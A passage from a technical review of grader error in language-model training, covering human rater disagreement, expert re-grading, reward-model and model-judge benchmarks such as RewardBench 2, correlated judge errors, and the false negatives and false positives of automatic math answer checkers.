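Agreement on general chatbot responses has not obviously improved since then. *HREF* (2024) collected four judgements on each pair of responses and found average agreement of 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across task categories. The annotators for *RMB* (2024) agreed 70% of the time about which response was more helpful and 86% of the time about which was more harmless. Raters may well be no worse than in 2020, but they now compare better responses, which often differ less from each other.

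Professional experts also disagree with each other. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts from 44 occupations to compare work by OpenAI's and other companies' models with work by human professionals. A comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed 70.8% of the time. They could also declare a tie, and a tie against a win counts as half an agreement, so two raters choosing at random among win, tie and loss would score 56% on this measure, not 50%. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's.

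The largest set of expert judgements comes from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians decide whether a response to a medical question meets a written criterion, such as advising emergency care when it is needed. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians and found that the physicians were split on 22.5% of cases. Nearly all cases had two graders, so agreement was about 78%. Physicians said the criterion was met 77% of the time, so they would agree on 65% of cases by chance. Correcting for this gives a kappa a little under 0.4.

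Differences in how strict the physicians were explain very little of this disagreement. The individual physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in decisions, the criterion being applied for 15.8%, and the particular case for the remaining 81.8%. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians reduced the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points, so dismissing the worst graders would not have fixed the problem. The physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on the borderline ones. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares two groups of physicians grading Chinese medical responses, describes a similar pattern. Physicians there often disagreed about plausible responses that left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care.

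Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell how much of the case-by-case variation came from individual physicians being inconsistent, because no physician graded the same case twice. They cite a study in which pathologists re-read borderline breast biopsies and matched their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Studies that repeat items give mixed results. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose the response they would prefer to receive, then repeated the task three days later. They chose the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. In the 29 comparisons where they had at first called one response only slightly better, they chose it again in 17, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Differences in taste between people cannot explain the changed choices, since each person was compared with themselves.

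The raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* were much more consistent with themselves. When they rated the same pair of responses again, their scores changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. But they agreed only weakly with each other about whether two responses were similar in meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure like kappa that can handle ordered scales) of 0.33. They agreed better about similarity of form, with an alpha of 0.61. Careless raters would also have been inconsistent with themselves, so these raters probably had different ideas of what "similar in meaning" meant.

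### When experts re-grade the labels

Expert re-grading compares labels with the judgement of someone who is supposed to be more reliable, rather than with a peer's. It usually produces an *overturn rate*, the share of original labels that the expert rejects. OpenAI's researchers agreed with their labelers on 77% of the summary comparisons, which gives an overturn rate of 23%. But the researchers also disagreed with each other on 27% of those comparisons. An overturn rate is weak evidence about mistakes unless we also know how often a second expert would overturn the first.

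The choice of which labels an expert reviews also affects the results. In DisaBench, a fifth rater settled the 143 disputed responses, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe. This raised the overall harm rate from 17.5% to 23.6%, because disputed responses were harmful more than twice as often as those the annotators had agreed on. Discarding the disputed responses to get cleaner data would therefore have made the models look safer than they were.

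However, settling disputes doesn't correct labels that are unanimous but wrong. If two raters make independent mistakes and agree 73% of the time, only about 3.5% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If they are also both misled on a tenth of all pairs, as in the third row of the earlier table, the figure is about 18%. Having an expert re-grade a random sample of the agreed labels would distinguish between these cases, provided the expert doesn't share the raters' bias.

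Checks of whole sets of labels are less common. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), professionals reviewed the safety labels that came with synthetic training data in 11 languages, and endorsed them in 78.2% of 600 judgements. The other 21.8% includes unsure and skipped responses, so it is not an error rate. People are also probably more likely to endorse an existing label than to choose the same label from scratch.

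Some researchers re-grade with a model instead. *RLTHF* (2025) describes training a reward model on all the human choices in a dataset, then reversing the choices it disagreed with. This changed 25% of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and 20% in the Reddit summary data. Against a common baseline, policies trained on the altered labels won 55.7% of comparisons on the first dataset, up from 51.0% with the original labels, and 60.2% on the second, up from 59.4%. The reversals probably corrected more mistakes than they introduced, at least on Anthropic's data. The share of labels reversed may still differ from the true error rate, even though the formula implies similar rates (25% and 17%). A reward model will also disagree with people about close calls where either choice is defensible, and it cannot be relied on to correct a bias it learned from the same labels.

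OpenAI combined the two approaches in 2024. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to critique other models' answers, using examples in which contractors had inserted subtle bugs into code and described each one. The critic then found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called "flawless", even though most of these tasks did not involve code. This is strong evidence that answers people rate as flawless can contain errors. It doesn't show how often such ratings are wrong, because the number of errors found depends on how many answers were searched, and the critic may have missed some.

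Because the team knew where each inserted bug was, it could directly count how many a reviewer missed, without relying on agreement. Contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example, caught substantially fewer bugs than the critic did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to shorter reviews, followed by gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead a person using it to re-grade. Contractors working with the critic invented fewer problems than the critic alone and caught a similar number of real ones.

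### Is disagreement noise or information?

Developers have often treated disagreement between raters as noise and tried to reduce it by averaging several raters' labels or removing unreliable raters. Many researchers object that this discards real differences in values. Another view is that some labels express no preference at all.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) defends the third view, drawing on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions on questions they had never thought about. One rater in its data scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent apart from wording, the same person's harm scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor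 and 0 to a reworded version.

The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but the details in its appendix support a smaller number. The team simulated panels of five raters judging 150 prompts. Drawing the panels only from the more consistent half of the raters, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts (11.3%). Drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% figure appears to add the two together (28 of 150), although only the first involves filtering out inconsistent raters. Similarly, the abstract attributes a 13-point shift in average ratings to filtering, but that is the gap between the two halves. Removing the less consistent half would move the average by roughly half as much.

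Their measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. But the prompts on a theme range from mild to severe, so a rater who distinguishes between them could look inconsistent. The more consistent raters judged requests more harshly, but nothing in the data establishes that the harsher judgements were right, so a changed verdict is not necessarily a correction.

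The ratings come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which draws nearly the opposite conclusion from them. Li and colleagues had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts, deliberately including many borderline ones, and argue that the disagreement reflects different values and experiences. For example, people who had seen more toxic content online gave higher harm scores, while more educated people gave lower ones. Models that took account of the individual rater also predicted the scores better. But the raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Li and colleagues respond that most of the variation comes from the prompts themselves, which limits how much traits could explain. That is fair, but much of the disagreement could still be noise.

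These positions are more compatible than they sound. When a rater answers the same question differently a second time and nothing relevant has changed, the difference is mostly noise. A stable disagreement between two raters needs another explanation, such as different values or different readings of the question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both will answer consistently, so repeating items won't reveal the misunderstanding, and clearer instructions would help more than a model that caters to both readings. Some dataset builders try to remove careless answers first. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes an image safety study that included five obviously harmless images as attention checks and screened out low-quality raters before interpreting the remaining disagreement.

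The HealthBench data suggest that physicians also disagree because conversations lack context or are ambiguously phrased, which developers could address. Physicians split on 28.0% of these cases, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the medical question itself had no settled answer. However, the distinction between these types of cases explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

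Which labels are wrong depends on what the labels are for, so even knowing exactly why people disagree would not settle the question. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between raters who extend the designers' own judgement, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who have the authority to decide how a model should behave. InstructGPT's developers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, so a labeler who departed from those preferences made an error, even if the choice was sincere. If raters instead have authority as representatives of the public, a minority choice is a legitimate vote. Suppose a comparison splits the public 60 to 40. A grader that always rewards the majority's choice makes no errors if the aim is to follow the majority, but it rewards a response that 40% of people would have rejected.

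## Accuracy benchmarks for reward models and model judges

Reward models learn from human comparisons, including mistaken ones, and add mistakes of their own. Model judges, which developers often use without special training, also make mistakes. To estimate how often either kind of grader is wrong, researchers usually give it responses whose quality is already established and count how often it prefers the right one.

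### From rankings to a score

Developers usually fit a reward model's scores to raters' choices with a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2.2 points higher than B, the formula gives a 90% chance that a rater would choose A. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 3 doesn't by itself mean that a response is good. Researchers therefore mostly test how reward models rank responses. Each test item has a prompt, one good response and one or more worse ones. The reward model gets the item right if the good response scores highest, and its accuracy is the share of items it gets right.

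The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, published the first widely used benchmark of this kind in 2024. Ai2's *RewardBench* consists of pairs in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. A grader that chose at random would score 50% on pairs, but only 25% if each item had one good response and three bad ones, so one can't directly compare scores from the two formats. A rough conversion extends the Bradley–Terry formula to several bad responses of equal quality:

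accuracy = odds / (odds + number of bad responses)

where the odds are those of the good response beating a single bad one.

| Accuracy with two responses | Accuracy with four |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 95% | 86% |

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that INF-ORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, scored 95.0% on RewardBench. It scored 76.5% on the successor, RewardBench 2, which mostly uses four responses per item instead of two. By this formula, the change in the number of responses explains nearly half of the drop. However, the formula treats all items as equally hard. A reward model that always picked the correct response on 90% of items and picked at random on the rest would also score 95% on pairs, but it would lose only 2.5 points with four responses.

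### RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out to make a harder test with prompts that reward models had not seen. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. The team checked all the prompts for overlap with 20 common tests of language models, then collected responses from 20 models and some human writers. The benchmark has 1,865 items in six domains:

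| Domain | Items | How the team identified good and bad responses | Scores of the top five graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree | 66–83% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked the instruction | 37–55% |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote, then a manual check | 70–81% |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied rubrics | 88–96% |
| Focus | 495 | Bad responses answered a subtly altered prompt | 86–95% |
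| Ties | 102 | Manual check | 83–88% |

Five of the six domains use one good response and three bad ones per prompt. The sixth, Ties, uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A grader does well on Ties if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

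Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The five highest overall scores in 2025 were between 76.1% and 77.2%. Some domains have so few items that sampling error alone is about 2 points either way, so the order of those five is weak evidence of which model is better. Models did worst at checking precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, where the best of the top five got 55% right.

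Scores have since risen. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists 84.1% for Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with only 8 billion parameters. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang et al., 2026) reports 90.7% for an Alibaba system in which an unmodified language model writes a rubric for each pair of responses and then compares them. A version that scored responses one at a time, which is the fairer comparison with Skywork's model, reached 86.1%. The main system's score also depended on its instructions for writing rubrics, and was 85.4% with the team's first draft of them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* database, which covers 188 graders, lists the benchmark as not saturated.

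The average can hide serious weaknesses. With a smaller language model as the judge, Jia and colleagues' system averaged 75.1% but scored 26.9% on precise instructions, about the score expected from guessing. *VERA* (2026) reports that, of two model judges given further training on other people's judgements, the larger one's average rose from 67.1% to 67.4% but its safety score fell from 81% to 57%. A developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the retrained judge, and might then have used its scores as rewards for responses to dangerous requests.

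Some of a model judge's errors depend on the order in which it sees the responses. *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 300 factuality items each. Both scored about 86% when they saw the four responses in a single order. Combining their verdicts over several orders raised accuracy to 91% and 90%, respectively.

### Does a higher score mean a better policy?

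Developers use these benchmarks to choose a reward model without training a policy with each candidate. The simplest use of a reward model is *best-of-N selection*, in which a policy writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tried 113 reward models on this task, with 16 responses per prompt and seven tests covering areas such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses. This correlation is strong, but the models ranged widely in quality, so it is a poor guide to choosing between two good ones. Best-of-N selection also closely resembles the benchmark's own task, since the reward model ranks a few responses from a fixed policy.

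The relationship was much weaker in training. The team trained one policy with each of 17 reward models, using an older reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The starting policy averaged 54.1 across nine tests. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% on the benchmark produced policies of similar quality, averaging around 60 on the same tests.

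The trained policy was often much weaker when the reward model had been built from a different base model than the policy, even if the reward model scored near the top of the benchmark. The drop was smaller when the reward model had learned from different prompts from those used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model, instead of using the finished reward model.

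Two papers from 2024 also tested whether benchmark scores track downstream results. *RMB* covers 49 kinds of real-world request and includes items on which a reward model must rank the best response above several others. It reports a positive correlation between its scores and performance on downstream alignment tasks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, which combines about 16,000 human preferences with questions that have checkable answers. Frick, Li and colleagues trained policies with different reward models, had people vote on the policies' responses on a public website, and checked which benchmark measures best predicted the votes. Raters disagree, which lowers the highest achievable score on the human preferences. Even Jia and colleagues' system reached only 82.3% on the Chinese portion, after Jia's team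 had marked obvious labeling errors.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak positive relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. Policies trained with equally accurate reward models could perform quite differently. One reason is that accuracy is an average over typical responses, while training pushes the policy toward the responses that the reward model scores highest.

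Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give another reason, which applies even if the reward model never ranks two responses wrongly. In the simplest form of policy training, the push toward a response is

probability of the response × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose a policy writes a good response half the time and a bad one half the time. A reward model that always scores them 0.51 and 0.49 has perfect accuracy, but the push toward the good response, which is its probability times how far its reward exceeds the average, is only 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Another reward model scores them 1 and 0 but reverses the scores on 10% of prompts. Its push is 0.25 toward the good response on 90% of prompts and 0.25 toward the bad one on the rest, which averages to 0.2 toward the good response. The policy therefore learns 40 times faster at first from the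 less accurate reward model, although it would eventually learn the wrong answer on a tenth of prompts.

This argument depends on the variance of the rewards over the policy's own responses. The same reward model can train one policy well and another poorly, which might help explain Malik and colleagues' results with mismatched base models. GRPO would remove the difference in the example, because it divides by the spread of scores within each group. But if the scores in a group differ only by noise, this division amplifies the noise.

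Other comparisons show that accuracy and training results are only loosely connected. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist-based judge that was less accurate on RewardBench than specialized reward models but trained better policies. Jia and colleagues replaced a conventional reward model with their rubric system and raised the trained policy's average on five tests from 68.4 to 71.3, but more than two thirds of that gain came from one test, and the policy got slightly worse on another.

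### Judges with a reference answer or a rubric

Some judges decide whether a single response is correct. Researchers test them by giving them a response, along with a reference answer or a rubric, and counting how many incorrect responses they accept and how many correct ones they reject. Rankings are less useful for these judges.

Two separate benchmarks are called VerifyBench. Gupta and Joshi report that the one by Yan and colleagues (2026) found a rough link between a judge's accuracy and its effect on training. Judges at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than before training, while judges at least 92% accurate improved it. On hard items, general-purpose language models lost about 20 points of accuracy, compared with 8 for the best systems. If the test had equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, 81% accuracy would mean a Youden's index of 0.62. Purely random errors at that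 level should slow learning without reversing it, so these judges' errors were probably systematic. The other VerifyBench, by Li and colleagues (2026), found that specialized judges were more accurate than general-purpose models but missed valid variants of the reference answer.

A single accuracy figure also obscures which way the judge errs. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes two mathematical graders that would have similar accuracy if half of the responses were correct:

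| | Language model judge on MATH-500 | AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 33.6% | 2.0% |
| False negative rate | 16.2% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy, if half of the responses are correct | 75% | 79% |
| Wrong share of paid rewards, same assumption | 29% | 3% |

The accuracies differ by 4 points, but about nine times as large a share of the first grader's rewards would go to wrong answers. The comparison probably makes AceMath look better than it is, because its incorrect responses were deliberately corrupted copies, which may be easier to reject than a policy's own mistakes.

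For rubrics, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several judges with the majority vote of three stronger models. The judges decided whether responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts met each criterion in a rubric:

| Judge | Medical: wrongly credited | Medical: wrongly refused | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly refused |
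|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Mahmoud and colleagues call these false positive and false negative rates, but in each domain they add up with the agreement rate to 100%, so they must be shares of all criteria. The conditional rates defined earlier are therefore higher. In the table, Qwen3 wrongly credited 37.1% of the medical criteria, so at least that many were unmet. GPT-4o-mini wrongly refused credit for 6.8%, so at most 93.2% were unmet. GPT-4o-mini's conditional false positive rate on medical criteria must then be between about 11% and 28%.

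All four judges were more likely to mark an unmet criterion as met than a met one as unmet, and the gap was wide for the weakest judge. These results reveal little about hard cases, because most criteria may be easy to judge. Gupta and Joshi report that 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85% in balanced accuracy on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so guessing would give 50%.

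The three reference models also make mistakes. On a separate set of responses, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to passes and fails. The reference models scored 79 to 81 out of 100, as did GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 on medicine and 75 on science. The gap between GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4o-mini was much smaller when they were compared with experts than when they were compared with the reference models. Disagreement among the experts may partly explain the smaller gap, as may mistakes shared by the stronger models.

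### Combining judges

A majority vote among model judges corrects fewer mistakes when the judges tend to make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested majority voting with nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 1,000 RewardBench pairs, the majority was right 92.7% of the time. Judges with the same individual accuracies but independent mistakes would have been right 99.5% of the time. The best single judge was right 95.5% of the time, though identifying that judge requires the correct labels.

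Kohli measured the correlation between the judges' errors and divided the number of judges by the design effect, the same correction that auditors use for rollouts of one task. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.44 provide 2.0 effective independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would provide only about 2.3 (1 / 0.44).

Kohli also used a set of 1,000 items on which the judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each item, and the majority label counted as correct. The nine judges' votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The judges were unanimous on about a third of the items and wrong on 9.1% of those. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, because models from the same company made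 only slightly more similar errors.

Hard items alone would cause some correlation, since every judge is more likely to fail on them, but Kohli found that item difficulty explained only a small part of the gap. Some of the apparent errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, although the result was similar on RewardBench, which has clearer answers. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones could be more independent.

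These results cast some doubt on benchmarks whose labels come from models. About half of the items in RewardBench 2 depend on language models' judgments about facts or safety. Kohli used the original RewardBench partly because GPT-4o and Claude models had supplied the factuality labels in RewardBench 2, so a judge from either family might score well by sharing their mistakes.

### When context moves the threshold

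Benchmarks normally give a judge each item in a fresh conversation, but in a training or review system, the judge may have done other work first. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, August 2026) tested whether earlier work changes a judge's verdicts.

Three open-weight models checked mathematical solutions that people had verified as correct, so any error a model reported was a false negative. Some checks followed an exchange in which the same model had checked and then repaired a different solution. For comparison, others followed an equally long exchange about an unrelated task. The request to check the new solution was identical in every case.

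Doing a check and repair earlier made all three models more lenient under each of five wordings of the instructions. The false negative rate, the share of correct solutions a model rejects, was 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than after an unrelated exchange. For Qwen3.6-27B, it fell from about 20% to about 16%.

A judge can become more lenient without becoming any better at telling right from wrong. To separate the two, Mazaheri and Mazaheri also tested the models on incorrect solutions and calculated a standard measure of discrimination:

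d′ = z(share of incorrect solutions rejected) − z(share of correct solutions rejected)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. They found no detectable change in d′, although their test for it was less sensitive than their test for leniency. What moved was the threshold for reporting an error. If d′ stays at 2, for example, cutting the false negative rate from 20% to 16% raises the false positive rate from about 12% to 16%.

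Greater leniency may have been an improvement for these models, because 82% of the 50 reported errors that Mazaheri and Mazaheri inspected by hand were not real errors. But a developer who measured a judge's error rates on a benchmark and then used the judge in a longer conversation could be relying on the wrong rates. The study covered only three fairly small models, which the team selected because their verdicts responded to framing, so the size of the effect in larger models is uncertain.

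### What a benchmark score leaves out

A public benchmark's items stay the same while developers train new graders, and some of the items end up in the training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports that the developers of one Skywork reward model removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and its successor were less closely related for other developers' reward models than for their own, and suggest that some developers had tuned their models to RewardBench. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, a blog post, notes that a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 82% on JudgeBench, a test of judging difficult reasoning, while OpenAI's o3-mini was reported at 80.9% after thousands of tokens of reasoning per item. The small model may be that good at judging, or its training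 data may resemble the test.

A benchmark score also depends on which items are included and how much each counts. In RewardBench 2, the 160 items about precise instructions together count as much as the 495 items about staying on topic. A developer training a coding assistant would want very different weights, and might need items on long programs, which the benchmark lacks. The proportion of good responses in a benchmark is also fixed, usually at one in four, whereas in training it depends on the policy and the task. When that proportion changes, the same error rates can produce very different shares of wrong rewards, as the easy and hard batches in the first section showed.

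Most importantly, the benchmark responses come from models other than the policy being trained. Benchmark developers often create bad responses by asking a model to introduce an error or answer a slightly different question. In training, a grader compares several attempts by one policy. These tend to resemble each other, and even people judge them less consistently, as in OpenAI's early work on summaries.

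Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a judge's accuracy varied with the model that wrote the responses and the difficulty of the problems. Working without reference answers, the judge rejected 68% of incorrect responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. It also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

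## Testing automatic answer checkers in mathematics and science

Many questions in mathematics and science have a short final answer, so developers can grade responses with an answer checker instead of a reward model or a model judge. The checker ignores the reasoning and tests only whether the model's final answer is equivalent to the reference answer. This is difficult because the same number or formula can be written in many forms, and a program recognises only the ones its programmers planned for.

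### How a correct answer gets lost

A checker first extracts the final answer from the response, often by looking for a box that the policy is prompted to put around it. It then normalises the answer, for example by deleting spaces and dollar signs. Finally, it compares the result with the reference answer as text, as a number within some tolerance, or with an algebra program.

Suppose the reference answer is 1/3 and a response ends with 12/36 in a box. The checker extracts 12/36, but its normalisation step only removes spaces and doesn't reduce fractions, so the text comparison finds no match and the reward is 0. A numerical comparison would have marked the response correct. If the response had left out the box, however, the checker could have failed to extract the answer, and a better comparison would not have helped. Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction method alone can shift scores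 on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four checker configurations on 2,062 unreduced fractions. One accepted them all, two rejected them all, and the fourth returned no verdict on any. A rejection isn't always a mistake, since some questions require a fraction in lowest terms.

### Re-checking the refusals

A stronger grader can find correct answers that a checker wrongly rejected. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this method on a training set of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. A small DeepSeek model wrote four responses to each problem, and a widely used program called Prime Verifier graded them. About 226,000 responses contained a boxed answer but got no reward. Two language models compared each of these with the reference answer and agreed that about 87,000 (38.5%) were correct.

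The abstract of *TinyV* reports that over 38% of "model-generated responses" were wrongly refused. This is misleading, because the 38% is a share of only the refused responses that had a boxed answer. The model wrote about a million responses, and less than 9% of them were wrongly refused. The false negative rate is the share of all correct responses that were refused, and the paper does not report how many responses were correct. If every response outside the refused, boxed group was correct and accepted, the rate would be about 10%. Some of those responses were surely wrong or had no boxed answer, which would make the rate higher.

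Xu and colleagues read 200 of the 87,000 responses themselves and found only one incorrect. This is good evidence that the rejections they counted as mistakes really were mistakes. The sample doesn't show how many of the other 139,000 responses were also correct, and the count is probably too low because it required two models to agree.

The most common cause of mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer, which a program built for formulas cannot interpret. Formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as writing an interval where the reference has an inequality. More than half of the rejections on problems from one collection of Chinese school mathematics were mistaken.

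The team also re-checked rollouts while training two models on 5,000 hard problems. By the end, 46.7% of the problems for one model and 50.5% for the other had produced at least one wrongly rejected rollout. These figures are cumulative and can only rise, so they don't show that the checker got worse. Figures for individual batches are more useful. Early in training, the checker found no correct rollout for about 50% of the problems in a batch, while the language models used for re-checking found none for only 35%. On the roughly 15% of problems where they differed, the policy had solved the problem at least once, but GRPO learned nothing from it because every reward was zero.

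### Comparing checkers with labelled answers

Re-checking the answers a checker rejected can't reveal the wrong answers it accepted, so researchers also need labels for accepted answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets and collected two responses to each question. GPT-4o labelled all 8,000 responses by comparing them with the reference answers. Its labels agreed closely with human judgements on a sample of 1,000 responses (a kappa of 0.93).

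Huang and colleagues report precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, so it equals 1 minus the wrong share of paid rewards. *Recall* is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, or 1 minus the false negative rate. They tested three popular checkers on responses from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Precision was at least 98% everywhere, but recall varied widely:

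| Training set | Verl checker | Qwen-Math checker | Hugging Face's Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepscaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 35% | 58% | 47% |

On the last set, which covers subjects such as physics and finance, two of the three checkers rejected more than half of the correct answers. Answers in this set are more varied and less structured than in mathematics. But the checkers also rejected some quite ordinary correct answers in mathematics. One response gave an angle as 45° where the reference answer was π/4. Another wrote out the formula for the number of ways to choose four things from n, where the reference used the standard symbol.

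Huang and colleagues also found that recall was lower on responses from stronger models. They attribute this to stronger models solving more complicated questions, whose answers are harder to compare. If so, a checker's false negative rate could rise during training because the policy is improving. However, they compared different models rather than checkpoints of one policy.

Math-Verify had a precision of 99.5% and a recall of 93.5% on DeepscaleR, but precision depends on how often the policy is right. If 80% of the responses were correct, the checker would have accepted about 1.9% of the wrong ones. That is close to the 2% assumed for the hard batch in the first section, where about half of the rewards went to wrong answers. But the checker may have accepted no wrong answers at all, because a few mistakes in GPT-4o's labels could account for the 0.5% of accepted answers that were labeled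 wrong. A sample made up mostly of correct answers has too few wrong ones to show which is the case.

### Rewriting the reference answer

Both of these methods rely on another fallible grader. Xin avoids needing one by rewriting a reference answer in a way that cannot change its meaning, such as adding a space. If the checker rejects the rewritten answer, that is certainly a false negative. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

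Xin applied 43 kinds of change to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations, including verdicts on answers changed to be wrong. Two were settings of Math-Verify, one for plain expressions and one for LaTeX, the notation language models usually use for formulas. The third was a text normaliser from DeepSeek's mathematics work. The fourth tried a text match, then a numerical match, then an algebra program.

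| Configuration | Accepted, supported forms only | Accepted, all 31,266 equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 42% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 80% |
| Text normaliser | 95.2% | 87% |
| Text, number, then algebra | 87.3% | 87% |

Xin's headline range of 53.8% to 95.2% comes from the middle column, which leaves out forms that a configuration was not built to handle. The paper describes the inputs as identical, but these exclusions mean that the configurations were scored on different sets of rewrites. The last column adds the excluded forms back in, using Xin's counts. The text normaliser no longer leads in that column, because it rejects all unreduced fractions and all the rewritten sets. Which column is relevant depends on the forms the policy writes. A policy that writes unreduced fractions loses the reward if the checker rejects them, whether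 or not the checker's documentation warned of this.

The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a paper that names the library but not the settings leaves out important information. The configurations also failed in different ways. The fourth configuration was right every time it returned a verdict, but it returned none on 12.7% of the rewrites, mostly because it couldn't parse them. A training system that scores a missing verdict as zero would still penalize those answers.

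For the LaTeX setting, 93.0% of the failures involved whitespace or punctuation. For example, it accepted a correct fraction but refused the same fraction followed by a full stop. That share is high partly because half of all the rewrites were of this kind, but the setting also refused 37% of them and only about 3% of the others. This is somewhat encouraging, because stripping a trailing full stop is much easier than writing a better algebra program.

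Xin points out that real policies don't produce these rewrites in equal proportions, so the LaTeX setting's 79.9% doesn't estimate its recall in training. Huang and colleagues measured a higher recall for Math-Verify on real responses to mathematics questions. Equivalence tests prove that particular defects exist, but auditors still need the policy's own responses to measure how often those defects matter.

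The same idea works in reverse for false positives. If a tester changes the reference answer so that it is certainly wrong, any acceptance is a proven error. Xin changed 1,287 numerical answers by one. Three configurations refused every one of the altered answers, but the fourth accepted 16.0%. This is the off-by-one error mentioned in the first section, and it comes from the rule for numerical matches, which accepts an answer if

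|answer − reference| ≤ 0.0001 × reference

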